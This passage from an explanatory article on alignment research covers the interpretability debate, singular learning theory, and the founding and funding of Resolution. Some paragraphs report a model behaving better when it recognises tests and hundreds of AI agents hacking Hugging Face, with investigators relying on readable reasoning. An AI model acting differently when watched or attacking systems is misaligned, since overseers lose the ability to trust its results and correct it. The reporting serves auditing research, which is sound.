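Gao replies that ambitious research has good tests of its own. One is circuit faithfulness, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests available. Gao also points to progress. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, whereas Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair because they trained their models from scratch to have simple circuits, but Gao expects the techniques to extend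 to existing models.

In the comments, a sceptic argued that nobody can fully understand a system that has absorbed so much detail about the world, because some structure elsewhere in the network could always overturn an explanation. Partial explanations are also hard to make robust when some heads compensate for others, as the backup name movers do. If Gao would settle for a partial explanation, the sceptic saw little difference between that and the pragmatic approach. The sceptic still wanted the ambitious projects to continue, because they seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.

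Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts of what the first dangerous systems will be like and when they will arrive. Google DeepMind's team thinks these systems will probably resemble today's language models and gives special weight to the chance that they arrive within two to five years. If so, methods that work on current models are worth developing. Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, which would make general knowledge more valuable. Neither side offers much evidence for its forecast.

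### Theories as a source of predictions

People on both sides accept parts of a middle position, in which researchers take ideas from a theory about what to measure or change and test them without assuming that the theory is right. Hoogland describes work on singular learning theory in this way. Because a theory of SGD is hard to develop, researchers model training as Bayesian learning, derive predictions and check them on networks trained by SGD. In the bracket experiment, such predictions were correct even where the theory's explanation was wrong.

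Google DeepMind's team would accept results of this kind. For example, it would welcome singular learning theory if the theory produced a method that "verifiably works" on an important task, though it warns that complex methods are often too hard to run on the largest models. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that the pragmatic and ambitious positions are each partly right but incomplete.

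### What laboratories have used

AI companies have adopted one of the borrowed theories, the Bradley–Terry model, on a large scale. It is the usual basis for reward models in RLHF, which Resolution calls today's primary alignment technique. In research, Anthropic has applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Incentive analysis had been used much less when Carey reviewed it in 2024. There had been a few experiments, and proposals to use it to measure manipulation and in safety audits. Resolution's founders, several of whom had worked on singular learning theory, wrote in 2026 that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models.

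Two investigations of leading models relied on simpler methods. According to Google DeepMind, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector from the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, and used it to suppress this awareness. The rate then rose to about 8%, so the auditors could not rely on the first result. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method. The vector could have carried some other concept that caused the misbehaviour directly, but the DeepMind team doubts that it did.

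The second investigation followed a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Levine reports that the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in readable text. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so this method may become less useful. Advocates of theory expect this kind of failure from methods that depend on how current models happen to work.

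### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus announced itself in October 2023 as a research organisation for singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, and expected from the start to broaden its research. In June 2026 four of its members (Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and the head of research, Daniel Murfet) founded a larger organisation called Sequent with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

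Two weeks after the launch, the founders discovered that a formal verification company was already called Sequent, so they renamed theirs Resolution. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that the new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the technique on which Watanabe's theorems depend.

Resolution draws on more than one theory. Its founders write that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. They hope to get that from scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge. In one such method, two AI systems debate in front of a judge. Game theory might show that honest debate is an equilibrium, but this would be useful only if training reached that equilibrium. Learning theory could help to find out whether it does.

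The founders also plan to automate much of the research, and think theory will help because proofs and experiments can each catch errors that the other misses. Levine gives an example of checking a proof, in which an OpenAI model auditing a list of open problems found a gap in the published proof about FairBots with limited search. Andrew Critch, who wrote the proof, then corrected the theorem. Resolution warns that mistakes in choosing definitions or experiments are much harder for people or machines to catch.

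In July 2026 the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to the project. Its chief executive called this its largest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The founders accept that all their research bets could fail. If they find only obstacles, they want to be free to say so loudly, which is one reason they did not join an AI company.
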